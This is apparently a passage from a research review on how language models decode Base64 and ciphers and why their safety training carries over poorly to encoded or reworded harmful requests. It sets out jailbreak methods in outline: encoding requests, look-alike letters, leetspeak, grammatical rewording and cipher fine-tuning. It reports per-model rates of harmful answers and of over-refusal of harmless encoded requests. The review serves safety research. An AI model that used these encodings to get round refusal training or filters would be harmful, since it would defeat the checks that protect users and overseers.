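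This rules out memorising whole strings, but not memorising small pieces. Base64 encodes each group of three bytes separately, and there are only 238,328 possible three-character groups of letters and digits. A large model might have learned many of these as a lookup table and decode new strings by joining known pieces. That would still be a general skill, since it works on any text, but it is different from carrying out the bit arithmetic. Tokenization makes a simple table less plausible, because tokens often cut across the four-character groups. The benchmark's results don't show which method models use, and its developer suggests studying a model's internals to find out.

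The scores imply a low error rate per group. A string of 130 characters has 44 groups, so if errors occur independently, a 58 per cent chance of getting every group right means the model decodes each one correctly about 98.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would get about eight of the 667 groups in a 2,000-byte random string wrong. English should be easier because the surrounding words help, and a few wrong letters seldom hide the meaning of a passage.

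### Newer models and less familiar ciphers

By late 2026, leading models could read the common encodings almost perfectly. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and at least 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones. Small differences between models mean little at this level. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran the same everyday tasks on current models daily for two weeks in August 2026 and found that scores varied enough from day to day to change the rankings.

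Models have struggled with less familiar encodings. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested five models on nine ciphers and codes, giving them one example of each. The scores below are for harmless texts and combine exact matches with two similarity measures, with 1 meaning perfect decoding.

| Form | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
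|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Morse code | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Vigenère cipher | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Bacon's cipher | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| AES (modern encryption) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

No model can decode AES without the key, so a model that recovers nothing scores 0.06 or 0.07. Models score no higher on Bacon's cipher, even though it simply replaces each letter with a fixed pattern of five symbols. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the encodings that occur in their pretraining data, but they did not count how often each one occurs. They also suggest that models may fail on Bacon's cipher because it multiplies the number of tokens by almost eight. The text might become too long and fragmented for a model to decode, even if it has learned the rule.

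In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) tested the more demanding skill of reasoning in cipher by prompting or fine-tuning up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while writing their reasoning in one of 28 ciphers. Models did better in ciphers that were more prevalent in pretraining data, which extends the pattern from McCoy's shift ciphers to a much wider range. Many models that could translate a cipher accurately into English still solved fewer problems when they had to reason in it. The correlation with prevalence therefore concerns reasoning in a cipher, which is a separate ability from reading it.

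Decoding is much harder when a model has to work out both the rule and the language. *Rashid* (2026) replaced the letters of texts in several languages using a table the model was not given, then asked the model to identify the language, work out the cipher and translate the text. The model usually guessed English, even when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, and it could not undo the cipher. Most encoded text on the web is easier to decode because it uses a standard rule and often a common language.

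### Learning a cipher from the prompt

Models can also learn part of a new code from examples in a prompt, without training on it. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing some of the words in a task with unrelated ones. In one version, each replaced word had a fixed substitute, so "school" always became "apple". In the other, the substitute was picked at random each time, which left nothing to decode. The fixed mapping was generated at random, so a model could not have memorised it.

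With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 72.3 per cent accuracy under the consistent replacement and 64.7 per cent under the random one. With 50 examples, the difference grew from 7.6 to 10.1 percentage points. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy was higher under the consistent replacement in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 points, and the same or slightly lower in the other three. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was more accurate overall but did not gain more from consistency.

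Part of the gain may come from associating the substitute words with a sentiment, which is simpler than decoding them. If "today" always replaces "love" in the examples, a model can learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without working out that "today" stands for "love". Even so, the result shows that a model can make some use of a code without pretraining on it.

### Evidence from inside the network

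A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a prediction. The "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that conversion to an earlier layer's output to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B and found that, as the model processed more examples of a consistent replacement, its deeper layers began to rank the substitute word above the original in places where the original would normally appear. They found no such trend when the replacements were random. They describe the evidence as promising but weak. It shows that the model learned to predict the substitutes, which is only part of understanding what they stand for.

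In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its final answers in English. They gave it 50 questions that each required two steps, such as naming the capital of the state where a particular astronaut was born. While the model was writing a ROT-13 word, the logit lens often showed the English version of that word in the middle and later layers, most clearly around layer 58. The model seems to have reasoned in English and converted the words into ROT-13 near the end of the network.

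This finding is about writing ROT-13, and reading it might work differently. Fang and Marks also note that their light fine-tuning changes relatively little of a model, which may have preserved its tendency to work in English. A model that learned a code another way might represent it differently.

Other methods of detecting decoding inside a network can mislead. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two small models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained a probe, a simple detector, to recognise harmful content from the models' internal activity on plain-text prompts, then applied it to the same prompts in 19 disguised forms. A standard statistical test suggested that one model had recognised the content in 17 of the forms and the other in 12. But the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and the probe could pick up that difference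 without any decoding. After the researchers controlled for length and discarded weak signals, only four forms remained for each model, and none was a true cipher. They treat the ciphers as unmeasured, since failing to detect decoding doesn't prove that none took place. Fang and Marks's result is less open to this objection because it relies on matches to specific English words, which a difference in length could not produce.

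### Whether encoded text is the cause

No published study appears to have removed encoded text from a pretraining corpus, retrained the model and measured whether it could still decode. All the evidence on how a cipher's frequency affects decoding comes from comparing different ciphers within the same models. Common ciphers probably also have more tutorials, programming tools and fine-tuning examples, any of which could explain why models decode them better.

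Fang and Marks's fine-tuning comes closest to an experiment on how models learn to decode. They first tried prompting several open models to reason in ROT-13, but the models could not do so coherently, even when given the table of letters. After fine-tuning on about 85,500 examples, their model could. Encoded text can therefore teach this skill when a developer adds a large, consistent supply of it. But the model's pretraining data almost certainly included some ROT-13, and the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have learned from scattered examples on the web.

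Researchers could test directly where models learn to decode by training three otherwise identical models. The first would train on a full corpus. The second would train on the same corpus after an existing filter, such as StarCoder2's, had removed files dominated by encoded data. The third would train on a corpus that also had tutorials and other pages showing plain text beside its encoding removed. If the second model decoded as well as the first and the third did much worse, that would mean models learn to decode mainly from tutorials and similar pages. Researchers would have to test each model both with and without written reasoning.

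A capable reasoning model may not need much practice with a particular code. o1 decoded likely sentences in a shift of 12 about as well as in ROT-13, even though ROT-13 is far more common. If a model knows the alphabet and can apply a rule one letter at a time, removing every ROT-13 message from its corpus would probably slow its decoding more than prevent it. Base64 takes more steps to decode, but its full rule is in public standards and programming guides, and a developer could not remove these without also removing material the model needs for ordinary programming.

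## Why safety training carries over poorly to other written forms

A model that can decode Base64 may not decline a harmful request written in Base64. Pretraining covers almost every form of text on the web, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) with the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model understands an input that its safety training did not cover.

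The result is a safety generalization gap, in which changing the written form of a text harms a model's safe behaviour more than its skills. Researchers have to test both to measure the gap.

### Testing skill and safety together

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, ran both tests on the same models. They encoded questions and requests with an artificial, reversible rule, chosen to differ from ordinary language and from standard ciphers. They then measured four quantities for each model:

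- **Uₒ:** utility on original inputs, the percentage of ordinary test questions in plain text that the model answers correctly.
- **Uₜ:** utility on transformed inputs, the same percentage when the questions are in encoded form.
- **Aₒ:** alignment failure on original inputs, the percentage of harmful requests in plain text that get a harmful answer.
- **Aₜ:** alignment failure on transformed inputs, the same percentage for encoded requests.

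The differences Uₜ − Uₒ and Aₜ − Aₒ measure how much the encoding changes skill and safety, respectively. If both skill and safe behaviour carried over to the encoded form, both differences would be close to zero.

The ordinary questions came from three standard tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The harmful requests came from AdvBench. Each test had 100 items. The team converted encoded answers back into English, and two language models then rated each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5. An answer counted as harmful only if both ratings were at least 3.

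Because the rule was new, the models had to learn it before they could take the tests. Before learning it, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on every encoded test and gave no harmful answers to encoded requests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models on encoded examples and put encoded examples in the prompt for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the main experiments, a tenth of the examples were harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer after the models learned the rule.

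| Model | How it learned the rule | Plain requests | Encoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | Fine-tuning | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 13.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 2.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 0.0 | 12.0 |

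Most of the models kept most of their skills on encoded text. Encoding lowered GPT-4.1 mini's general-knowledge score from 62.7 to 53.0 per cent, but its mathematics score rose from 83 to 88 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 points on any test. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, whose mathematics score fell from 75.0 to 4.7 per cent. Mistral 7B showed no safety gap between plain and encoded text because it already answered most harmful requests in plain text.

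Because exam scores and rates of harmful answers are hard to compare directly, Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with a similar length and structure. For example, they paired a request for an article on trafficking endangered species with one for an article on protecting them. On four of the fine-tuned models, encoding lowered the rate of successful answers to the harmless requests by 0.7 to 4.4 points and raised the rate of harmful answers to the harmful requests by 51 to 64 points.

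Encoding also affected behaviour unrelated to refusing requests. On a test of sycophancy, Gemini 3 Flash sided with the user's stated opinion over the reference answer 52.0 per cent of the time in plain text and 68.7 per cent in encoded text. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini went from 56.0 to 70.3 per cent. A test of social bias asked questions that could not be settled, such as whether a janitor or a professor had done better in high school, and the correct answer was always to say so. Gemini's rate of stereotyped answers rose from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 7.3 to 28.7 per cent. A moderation filter that missed encoded requests could not explain these changes, because the questions were harmless. Some of the extra errors may come from the models reading encoded text less accurately.

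The gap also appeared in larger models. Harmful answers rose from 2 to 63 per cent in Llama 3 70B and from 11 to 67 per cent in Gemma 4 31B. The gap was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3 to 18.7 per cent.

Commercial systems varied widely. GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of encoded requests and refused 70 per cent of them in plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies, which Li and colleagues attribute to a change in the provider's filtering. These results are for whole services in April 2026, including any filters around the model.

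The samples were also small. With 100 requests, a rate of 12 per cent is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. The more basic limitation is that the team deliberately taught each model a new code through fine-tuning, whereas models usually learn Base64 in pretraining, long before safety training. The gap could be larger or smaller for a code learned in that order. The fine-tuning also raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 0 to 13.3 per cent.

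### What harmful examples add

The models might have become less safe only because a tenth of the encoded examples were harmful. To check, Li and colleagues varied that share when fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and kept everything else the same. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Harmful share of training examples | Plain requests | Encoded requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 40.3 |
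| 5% | 2.0 | 61.3 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 74.0 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 79.7 |

About half of the effect at the highest share appeared without any harmful examples. Learning to read and write the code was enough to produce harmful answers. The failure rate on plain requests stayed low, so the fine-tuning had not simply erased the model's safety training.

In one run with no harmful examples, the model complied with 41 of the 100 encoded requests, refused 10, and gave answers too unclear to classify for the other 49. The 40.3 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the model refused the remaining requests.

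Harmless examples in the prompt were enough to produce a gap in the commercial models too. Harmful answers rose from 1 to 11 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 28 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude's rate was lower, at 12 per cent, when some of the examples were harmful, perhaps because those examples made it more likely to refuse everything in that form, but the team did not test this.

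### When a model cannot read the request

A model has to recover at least the gist of an encoded request before it can give a harmful answer. Li and colleagues showed this with Llama 3 8B by deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the encoded text, increasing the error rate from 5 to 40 per cent. The table compares the model's mathematics score with its rate of harmful answers.

| Error rate | Deletion: mathematics | Deletion: harmful answers | Insertion: mathematics | Insertion: harmful answers |
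|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0 | 64.3 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 18.7 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 60.7 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 36.0 |

Deleting characters eliminated the model's skill and its harmful answers together, and replacing characters had a similar effect. But when the team inserted characters, the model still gave many harmful answers after its test scores had fallen to almost zero. At the 30 per cent error rate, human readers judged 44 of 100 responses to harmful requests at least partly relevant, as were 40 of 100 responses to the harmless counterparts. A low test score is therefore weak evidence that a model understood nothing, because a mathematics question depends on every number and word, while a model can act on a general request after recovering only part of it.

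Most small models have this problem with Base64 even when the text contains no errors. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave 300 harmful requests in seven written forms to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models received no training or examples beforehand. Maddula sorted the 10,500 responses into four outcomes:

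- **Harmful compliance:** the model understood the request and gave usable help.
- **Safe response:** the model understood the request and gave no usable help.
- **Comprehension failure:** the model did not understand the request, so any harmlessness was accidental.
- **Indeterminate:** the response was empty, garbled or otherwise impossible to judge.

Each form produced 1,500 responses.

| Form | Harmful | Safe | Not understood | Indeterminate |
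|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 343 | 1,153 | 4 | 0 |
| With emojis | 304 | 1,194 | 2 | 0 |
| With invisible characters | 258 | 1,232 | 10 | 0 |
| Look-alike letters | 253 | 1,145 | 95 | 7 |
| Leetspeak | 36 | 906 | 547 | 11 |
| Mixed | 36 | 936 | 517 | 11 |
| Base64 | 2 | 494 | 984 | 20 |

Only 0.13 per cent of the responses to Base64 requests were harmful, compared with 22.87 per cent in plain text, but 65.60 per cent of the Base64 responses were comprehension failures. A score that counts only harmful answers would leave out these failures and make the models look far safer in Base64. Of the 343 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer in plain text, 299 became comprehension failures in Base64, 34 became safe responses and 10 were indeterminate.

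Models often wrote that they had decoded a message, then answered a different request from the one it contained. Mistral 7B responded to one harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce and to another with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B wrote a plan for a pineapple-themed birthday party. GPT-4 made the same kind of fluent guesses with rare shift ciphers.

A simple formula shows why these results can't rule out a safety gap:

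P(harmful answer) = P(model understands) × P(harmful answer | model understands)

If a model can decode 5 per cent of encoded requests and gives harmful answers to 60 per cent of those, it gives harmful answers to only 3 per cent of all encoded requests. If a later version can decode 95 per cent and still answers 60 per cent of those harmfully, the overall rate rises to 57 per cent through better decoding alone. Leading models now decode common encodings almost perfectly, so their safety no longer benefits from failures to decode and depends on how they treat a request after decoding it.

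Maddula's data can't give a reliable estimate of the second probability, because the study counted short refusals as safe whether or not the model had decoded the request. It also had no harmless encoded requests, which could have shown the difference. Gemma 2 9B, which had the fewest comprehension failures on Base64, gave harmful answers to 0.67 per cent of Base64 requests, compared with 12 per cent in plain text. Some of that gap may come from refusals of requests it hadn't decoded, so the figures don't establish that it was safer in Base64.

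Maddula's method classed about 73 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's Base64 responses as safe, but most of these were probably refusals of text the model could not read. Zhang and colleagues found that it could not decode Base64, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same. The latter paper also reports that two larger Qwen2.5 models, which could decode Base64, gave harmful responses to about a fifth of 150 encoded requests. The requests and scoring differed from Maddula's, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they fit the idea that the danger appears once a model can decode.

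Maddula's totals also depend heavily on one model and on an automated judge. Mistral 7B produced 85 per cent of the harmful responses. A human annotator agreed with only 19 of 29 of the judge's comprehension-failure labels on leetspeak, mixed and Base64 requests, and considered six of the others safe responses. The true rate of comprehension failure may therefore be lower. Maddula sampled each prompt once, in English, and used models compressed to 4-bit precision, which may have made them worse at decoding.

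### Refusing everything

To interpret a refusal, researchers need to know how the model responds to harmless requests in the same form. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in plain text and with look-alike letters. All four models could read the look-alike letters, with decoding scores between 0.88 and 0.98. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

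| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

All four models refused between 91 and 99 per cent of harmful requests written in look-alike letters, so a benchmark containing only harmful requests would rate them as similarly safe. But they differed widely in how often they refused harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues define the harm gap as the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. Llama's harm gap fell from 82 points to zero because it refused nearly everything written in look-alike letters, while Qwen still had a gap of 61 points.

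The encoded prompts included a notice that the text was encoded. When the researchers paired this notice with plain text, it explained most of the loss for two of the models, while the letters explained most of it for a third. Some models therefore seem to react to being asked to decode something, regardless of what it contains.

The effect also depends on the written form. With a different set of unusual letters, Llama refused 59 per cent of harmful requests and 41 per cent of harmless ones. These results come from small models tested on two mild disguises. None of the four models could read Base64.

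Li and colleagues' models answered too many harmful requests, while these models refused too many harmless ones. In both cases, safety training failed to generalize. When a request is written in an unfamiliar form, a model's refusals depend less on whether the request is harmful.

### Whether models recognise the harm

A model might answer an encoded harmful request because it did not recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm but did not refuse. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction for safety classifiers. They argue that more training on safe and unsafe verdicts could correct a bad decision, but could not help if the classifier had no information about the harm.

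Researchers look for this information by training probes on a model's internal activity. They often report a probe's AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues trained probes on plain-text prompts and applied them to encoded ones in the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In layers 16 to 20, the probes' AUC was about 99 per cent for plain prompts and 80 per cent for encoded ones. In the earliest layers, it was about 50 per cent for encoded prompts. The model therefore represented the harm in encoded requests, but later and less clearly than in plain ones.

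Decoding still depended on the early layers. When the team switched off the changes that fine-tuning had made to the first eight layers, successful decoding fell from 85.3 to 2.3 per cent, while performance on plain text did not drop. Switching off the changes to later layers left most of the decoding intact but lowered scores on encoded questions. The model seems to have begun decoding in the early layers and used the result in later ones, where the signs of harm also became visible.

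The team then used activation patching, copying selected internal activity from the plain version of each harmful request into the model while it processed the encoded version. Harmful answers fell from 52 to 2 per cent in the model that had seen no harmful examples, and from 68 to 8 per cent in the one trained with a 10 per cent share. Both models could still refuse when given the kind of internal signal that plain text produces. However, the copied activity may also have carried other information about the plain request, so the experiment does not prove that a missing harm signal was the only problem.

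A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write out the request in plain English before answering, harmful answers to encoded requests fell from 40.3 to 14.3 per cent. For Gemma 7B, they fell from 49.3 to 20.7 per cent, close to its rate of 17.7 per cent on plain requests. Ordinary safety training worked much better once the model had written out the request. The gap in harmful answers between encoded and plain requests therefore depends on how a model decodes. Models that write out their decoding may be safer than those that don't, although Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave harmful answers with their default reasoning settings.

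### Changing the grammar instead of the letters

Safe behaviour can fail to carry over even when a request stays in ordinary English. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions and statements. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had ten attempts at each request, and one harmful answer counted as a failure.

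In every model, the worst form produced more failures than the original commands, with increases ranging from 15 points for Tülu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. Allowing ten attempts makes these figures larger. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points when the model gave only its most likely answer. The models didn't need to decode anything, so poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the increases.

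Klerings and colleagues trained probes to detect harm in the commands and found that the probes were about 70 per cent accurate on both the commands and the other forms. They conclude that the models still recognised the harm but did not act on it. The evidence for recognition is modest, since guessing would be right half the time. Rewording did not make harm harder for these probes to detect, but a better probe might have found a difference.

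The researchers' experiments on what causes refusal provide stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, they found an internal feature associated with commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse all 97 of the reworded harmful requests that it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen features made it refuse only 18 per cent of the time. Weakening the command feature turned 23 per cent of refusals into answers, but only 8 per cent of refusals into harmful answers.

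Harm evidently still mattered. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse only about half to two-thirds of the reworded harmless requests it had previously answered, even though those requests resembled harmful ones. In a separate test on everyday commands, three other models almost never refused. Refusal thus seems to depend on harmful content combined with a familiar grammatical form. A model with this weakness could recognise the harm in an encoded request and still not refuse, although Klerings and colleagues did not test encoded text.

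### How far to trust the probes

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in languages with little training data as in English, even though refusals fell from 87.9 to 43.9 per cent. They concluded that models detected the harm in those languages but their threshold for refusing was too high. Balani and Panda (2026) responded in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, using translated prompts to show that a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies harm.

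Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, using two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The harmless prompts were unrelated everyday instructions in the easy set and came from XSTest, which is designed around safe requests that sound unsafe, in the hard set. A rule based only on prompt length reached an AUC of 69 per cent on the easy set and 53 per cent on the hard set, so a probe could score better on the easy set by detecting length instead of harm.

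On Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's AUC with easy controls was at least 97.7 per cent in every language. With hard controls, it was 99.3 per cent in French but only 78.6 per cent in Swahili, 79.1 per cent in Telugu and 56.1 per cent in Amharic. The second model showed a similar pattern. The probe's near-perfect results in Amharic with easy controls therefore depended mostly on superficial differences between the two groups of prompts.

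Poor translation does not fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, but the AUC fell by 20.8 points in Telugu, 3.9 in Arabic and 1.9 in Vietnamese. Tokenization may have contributed. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens per English word for Telugu, and longer token sequences might weaken the signal of harm. The same might happen with encoded text, which also breaks into many tokens. But Hindi used more than five tokens per English word and lost only 6.9 points. Nine languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

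Balani and Panda also describe the harmful half of their hard set as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which makes it unclear exactly what the probe was separating. Their result is a good reason to distrust easy controls, but it is weaker evidence about how well models recognise harm in Amharic or Swahili.

Memorisation is another source of error, because a probe trained on the plain version of a prompt may recognise the same prompt in disguise without detecting any harm in it. Zhang and colleagues measured this in their two safety classifiers, using text interleaved with invisible characters. When the probe had been trained on the plain versions, its results suggested that the classifiers had recognised the harm but failed to block it in 17 and 23 of 100 cases. With prompts that were not in the probe's training data, the figures fell by more than half, to 8 and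 7, though some failures to act on recognised harm remained.

Li and colleagues avoided the most obvious versions of these errors. They trained their probes on a separate set of prompts and matched each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and structure. Their AUC of 80 per cent is therefore better evidence than a near-perfect score with easy controls would be. It suggests that encoding weakens recognition without removing it, but they tested only one small model, using a code they had taught it.

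### The role of narrow training examples

If models learn to refuse mainly in familiar forms, the examples used in later training should be biased towards those forms. Klerings and colleagues checked the data for three open model families, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tülu 3, by classifying the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59 to 87 per cent of these sentences, depending on the family and the stage of training.

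The researchers then tested whether this bias causes the problem by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been instruction-tuned. When all the safety examples were commands, the model gave harmful answers to 85 per cent of requests in the worst grammatical form. When the safety examples included all the forms, the rate for that form fell to 8 per cent. General skills stayed about the same, but the failure rate on ordinary commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent, probably in part because fewer of the safety examples were commands. The researchers used only a tenth of the original training data, and a larger set might have avoided this trade-off.

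More training of the usual kind helped with encoded requests but did not close the gap with plain text. Zhang and colleagues followed one published recipe through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in encoded text, so encoded text remained about 35 points behind. The refusal rate for harmful encoded requests went from 99 to 94 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance, so a benchmark that measured only that rate would have missed the improvement.

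Li and colleagues tested the effect of written form most directly. While teaching Llama 3 8B their code, they gave one version of the model refusal examples in plain text and another version the same examples in encoded form. Without refusal examples, the model gave harmful answers to 40.3 per cent of encoded requests. Plain-text examples reduced this only to 38.3 per cent, while encoded examples reduced it to 8.3 per cent, with little effect on ordinary skills. The team tested only the code used in training, so the experiment can't show whether refusal training in one encoding would help with another.

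## Whether models learn harmful content from encoded documents

Safety training affects how a model responds to an encoded request, but what the model learned from encoded documents during pretraining is a separate question. No published study appears to have trained a model on facts that occur only in encoded form and then asked about them in ordinary language. Related experiments suggest that models often fail to apply what they learn in one written form to another unless the training data links the two.

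### What next-token training could teach

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented thousands of facts for their experiments in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, including "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." In ROT-13, that sentence becomes "Nedbhf vf n fcvpr rkgenpgrq sebz pryrel fgnyxf." A model training on the encoded sentence can reduce its loss on "pryrel" (celery) in several ways.

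The easiest way for a model to predict a ROT-13 passage about spices is to learn which letters tend to follow which in ROT-13 text. This requires no decoding and teaches the model nothing about spices. A model that has partly learned the cipher can make better predictions by decoding "fcvpr" as "spice" and predicting that the name of a plant will follow. In that case, the passage gives it decoding practice.

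If the sentence occurs often enough, the model can also memorise that "Nedbhf" goes with "pryrel". It could then complete the sentence in ROT-13 but might be unable to answer a question about Arqous in English. To do that, it would have to represent "Nedbhf" and "Arqous" the same way internally, even though "Arqous" may never have appeared in plain text in its training data. Training would also have to attach the fact about celery to that shared representation and leave the last layers to convert the answer into ROT-13. A question in English would then activate the same representation, and the last layers would produce "celery" instead of "pryrel".

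Fang and Marks fine-tuned a model that seemed to reason in English and then convert its words into ROT-13, which suggests that a network can work this way. But next-token training doesn't require it, because memorising the encoded string also lowers the loss. A reasoning model might still recover the content of a memorised string by encoding the name "Arqous", recalling the ROT-13 sentence and decoding it step by step.

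Some encoded documents could teach behaviour instead of facts. If a helpful answer follows an encoded request, the model learns to predict that kind of answer. Fine-tuning research has shown that encoded examples can teach a model harmful behaviour, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests ways to detect this. Fine-tuning supplies many consistent examples late in training, whereas a web corpus would contain a few inconsistent ones among trillions of tokens.

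It is also unclear how far such behaviour would spread. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several studies in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, made models misbehave in many other areas. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, harmful encoded examples mainly affected answers to encoded requests.

### Facts learned in another language

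Experiments on whether models share facts between languages come closest to testing encoded documents. Gaber and colleagues pretrained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on two languages at once. They added 2,048 invented facts to the training data, each paraphrased in many short documents. A fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. The team then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted the equation

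accuracy = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂

where N₁ is the number of times a fact appeared in the language of the question and N₂ is the number of times it appeared in the other language. The transfer score is 100 × β₂/β₁. A score of 100 per cent means that reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question, and zero means that it doesn't help at all.

| Two forms of text | Transfer score |
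|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, 7-billion-parameter model | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, 7-billion-parameter model | −1.5% |
| Two copies of English using the same tokens with different meanings | −2.6% |
| Two copies with separate tokens, mixed together in 60% of documents | 71.8% |
| Two copies sharing only the 2% most frequent tokens | 59.9% |

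Gaber and colleagues treat the small negative scores as noise around zero. At a score of 0.9 per cent, reading a fact 1,000 times in Arabic would help about as much as reading it nine times in English. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a straight-line fit is only approximate. A curved fit gave different scores but mostly the same ranking.

The two copies of English are the most informative case because they had the same grammar, vocabulary and division into tokens. They differed only in the token number assigned to each word, and this was enough to prevent transfer. The model learned very similar relationships among the words in each copy but did not connect the matching words across copies.

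The version in which the same tokens had different meanings is closest to a cipher such as ROT-13, which also gives ordinary tokens new meanings (for example, "be" stands for "or"). Real encodings are less regular after tokenization, which probably makes it harder for a model to connect encoded text with plain text.

The high score for mixed documents suggests how a model could make the connection. Gaber and colleagues replaced words in one copy with their counterparts in the other, but left the documents containing the invented facts unmixed. The model learned from other documents that the two copies matched, and most of the value of the facts then carried over. Tutorials that print plain text beside its encoding could have a similar effect, though they make up far less than 60 per cent of a corpus. Mixing also worked far less well for real languages, reaching only 2.2 per cent for English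 and Arabic.

These experiments differ from encoded web text in two ways, with opposite implications. Each language made up half of the training data, so the models had billions of tokens to learn it from, far more than any encoding is likely to supply. But leading models can now decode Base64 almost perfectly, so they have some connection between encoded and plain text, which Gaber and colleagues' models may have lacked between their two languages.

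However, a model that can translate doesn't necessarily share facts between languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, cite earlier work showing that even leading multilingual models struggle to answer in one language when the fact was expressed in another. In their own experiment, they took 500 facts, deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of them, and continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on the remaining Persian text. Most of the facts the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. For Persian-related subjects, which were rare in the English data, its answers were close to chance.

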